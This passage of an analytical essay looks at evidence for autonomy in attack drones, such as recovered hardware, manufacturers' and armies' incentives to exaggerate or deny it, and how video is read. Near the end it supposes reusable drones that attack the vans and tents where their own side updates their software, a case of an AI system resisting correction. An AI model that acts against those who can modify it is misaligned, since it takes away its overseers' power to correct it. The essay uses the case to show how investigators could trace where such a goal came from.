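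But attack drones that work properly destroy most of this evidence. Examiners mainly recover intact drones that failed to explode, and these may have run a different version of the software from those that hit their targets. The next batch may also have encrypted storage. Even with a complete copy of the network, examiners could not reliably determine its goals.

### Reasons to overstate or understate autonomy

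Manufacturers have a reason to make their products sound intelligent. Kronshtadt promoted drone swarms from 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that it had fielded any, and Ukrainian soldiers CSIS interviewed could not confirm their use. Manufacturers have the opposite incentive when autonomy becomes a legal or political problem, as STM's denial may illustrate. Neither STM's brochure nor its denial went against the company's interests at the time, so neither deserves much weight.

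Armies have mixed incentives too. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, according to a separate Tom's Hardware report, which gives its officials a reason not to confirm the "Terminator mode" test. However, officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, and a developer hoping for that change might want to show that the technology already works. When Klochkov warned about the Shahed, he also complained that Ukraine was developing its own weapons too slowly, which sounds more urgent if the Russian drone is very capable.

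After a weapon kills civilians, the army that used it might prefer to blame a machine's error, while the enemy might call it a killer robot to attract attention or press for tighter sanctions on chips. Supporters of a treaty can cite a first autonomous killing as proof that one is urgently needed, and opponents can call the same weapon an ordinary loitering munition.

A claim made with such motives can still be true, but the motives are a reason to prefer details that someone else can check, such as a missing modem, to labels like "fully autonomous". Expert readings of video are better evidence than labels but weaker than checkable details. When ZALA, the maker of Russia's Lancet munition, publicised a hit on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's than an onboard algorithm's. They may well be right, but a good enough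 algorithm could produce a similar flight path.

### What would point to a self-set goal

None of these cases requires us to suppose that a weapon set its own goal. Velykyi Burluk comes closest, if the drones did abandon a planned mission. But an instruction to attack any group of vehicles found on the way, or a pilot who spotted the vehicles, would have produced the same result.

Better evidence would need a record of the weapon's conduct before and after a change. A reusable drone would reveal more than most of the drones in these cases, which explode in their first attack, before an observer can see the same machine behave differently under similar conditions.

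Suppose reusable drones hunt radars reliably for a month, then start flying past active radars to destroy the vans where their own side's technicians update the drones' software. The drones have no communications link at the time, the vans match nothing in the target profile, and no order mentions them. When the technicians move the equipment into tents, the drones attack the tents and ignore the empty vans. This would be hard to explain as a recognition error, because the tents look quite different from the vans, and the drones attacked whichever held the equipment that could change their software.

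Investigators would still have to find out where the goal came from. An enemy might have tampered with the drones, or a member of the crew might have loaded a second mission. Training might also have produced the goal by accident, with no one noticing until the drones came across an update van. To check, investigators could take a copy of the software saved before the first flight and run it in a simulator with the same vans and tents. If the copy attacks them too, training produced the goal. If the copy still hunts radars when given the drones' stored memories, but the software recovered from the drones attacks the vans, the policy changed in service. The update records and the learning code might then show whether a person or the drones' own learning changed it.
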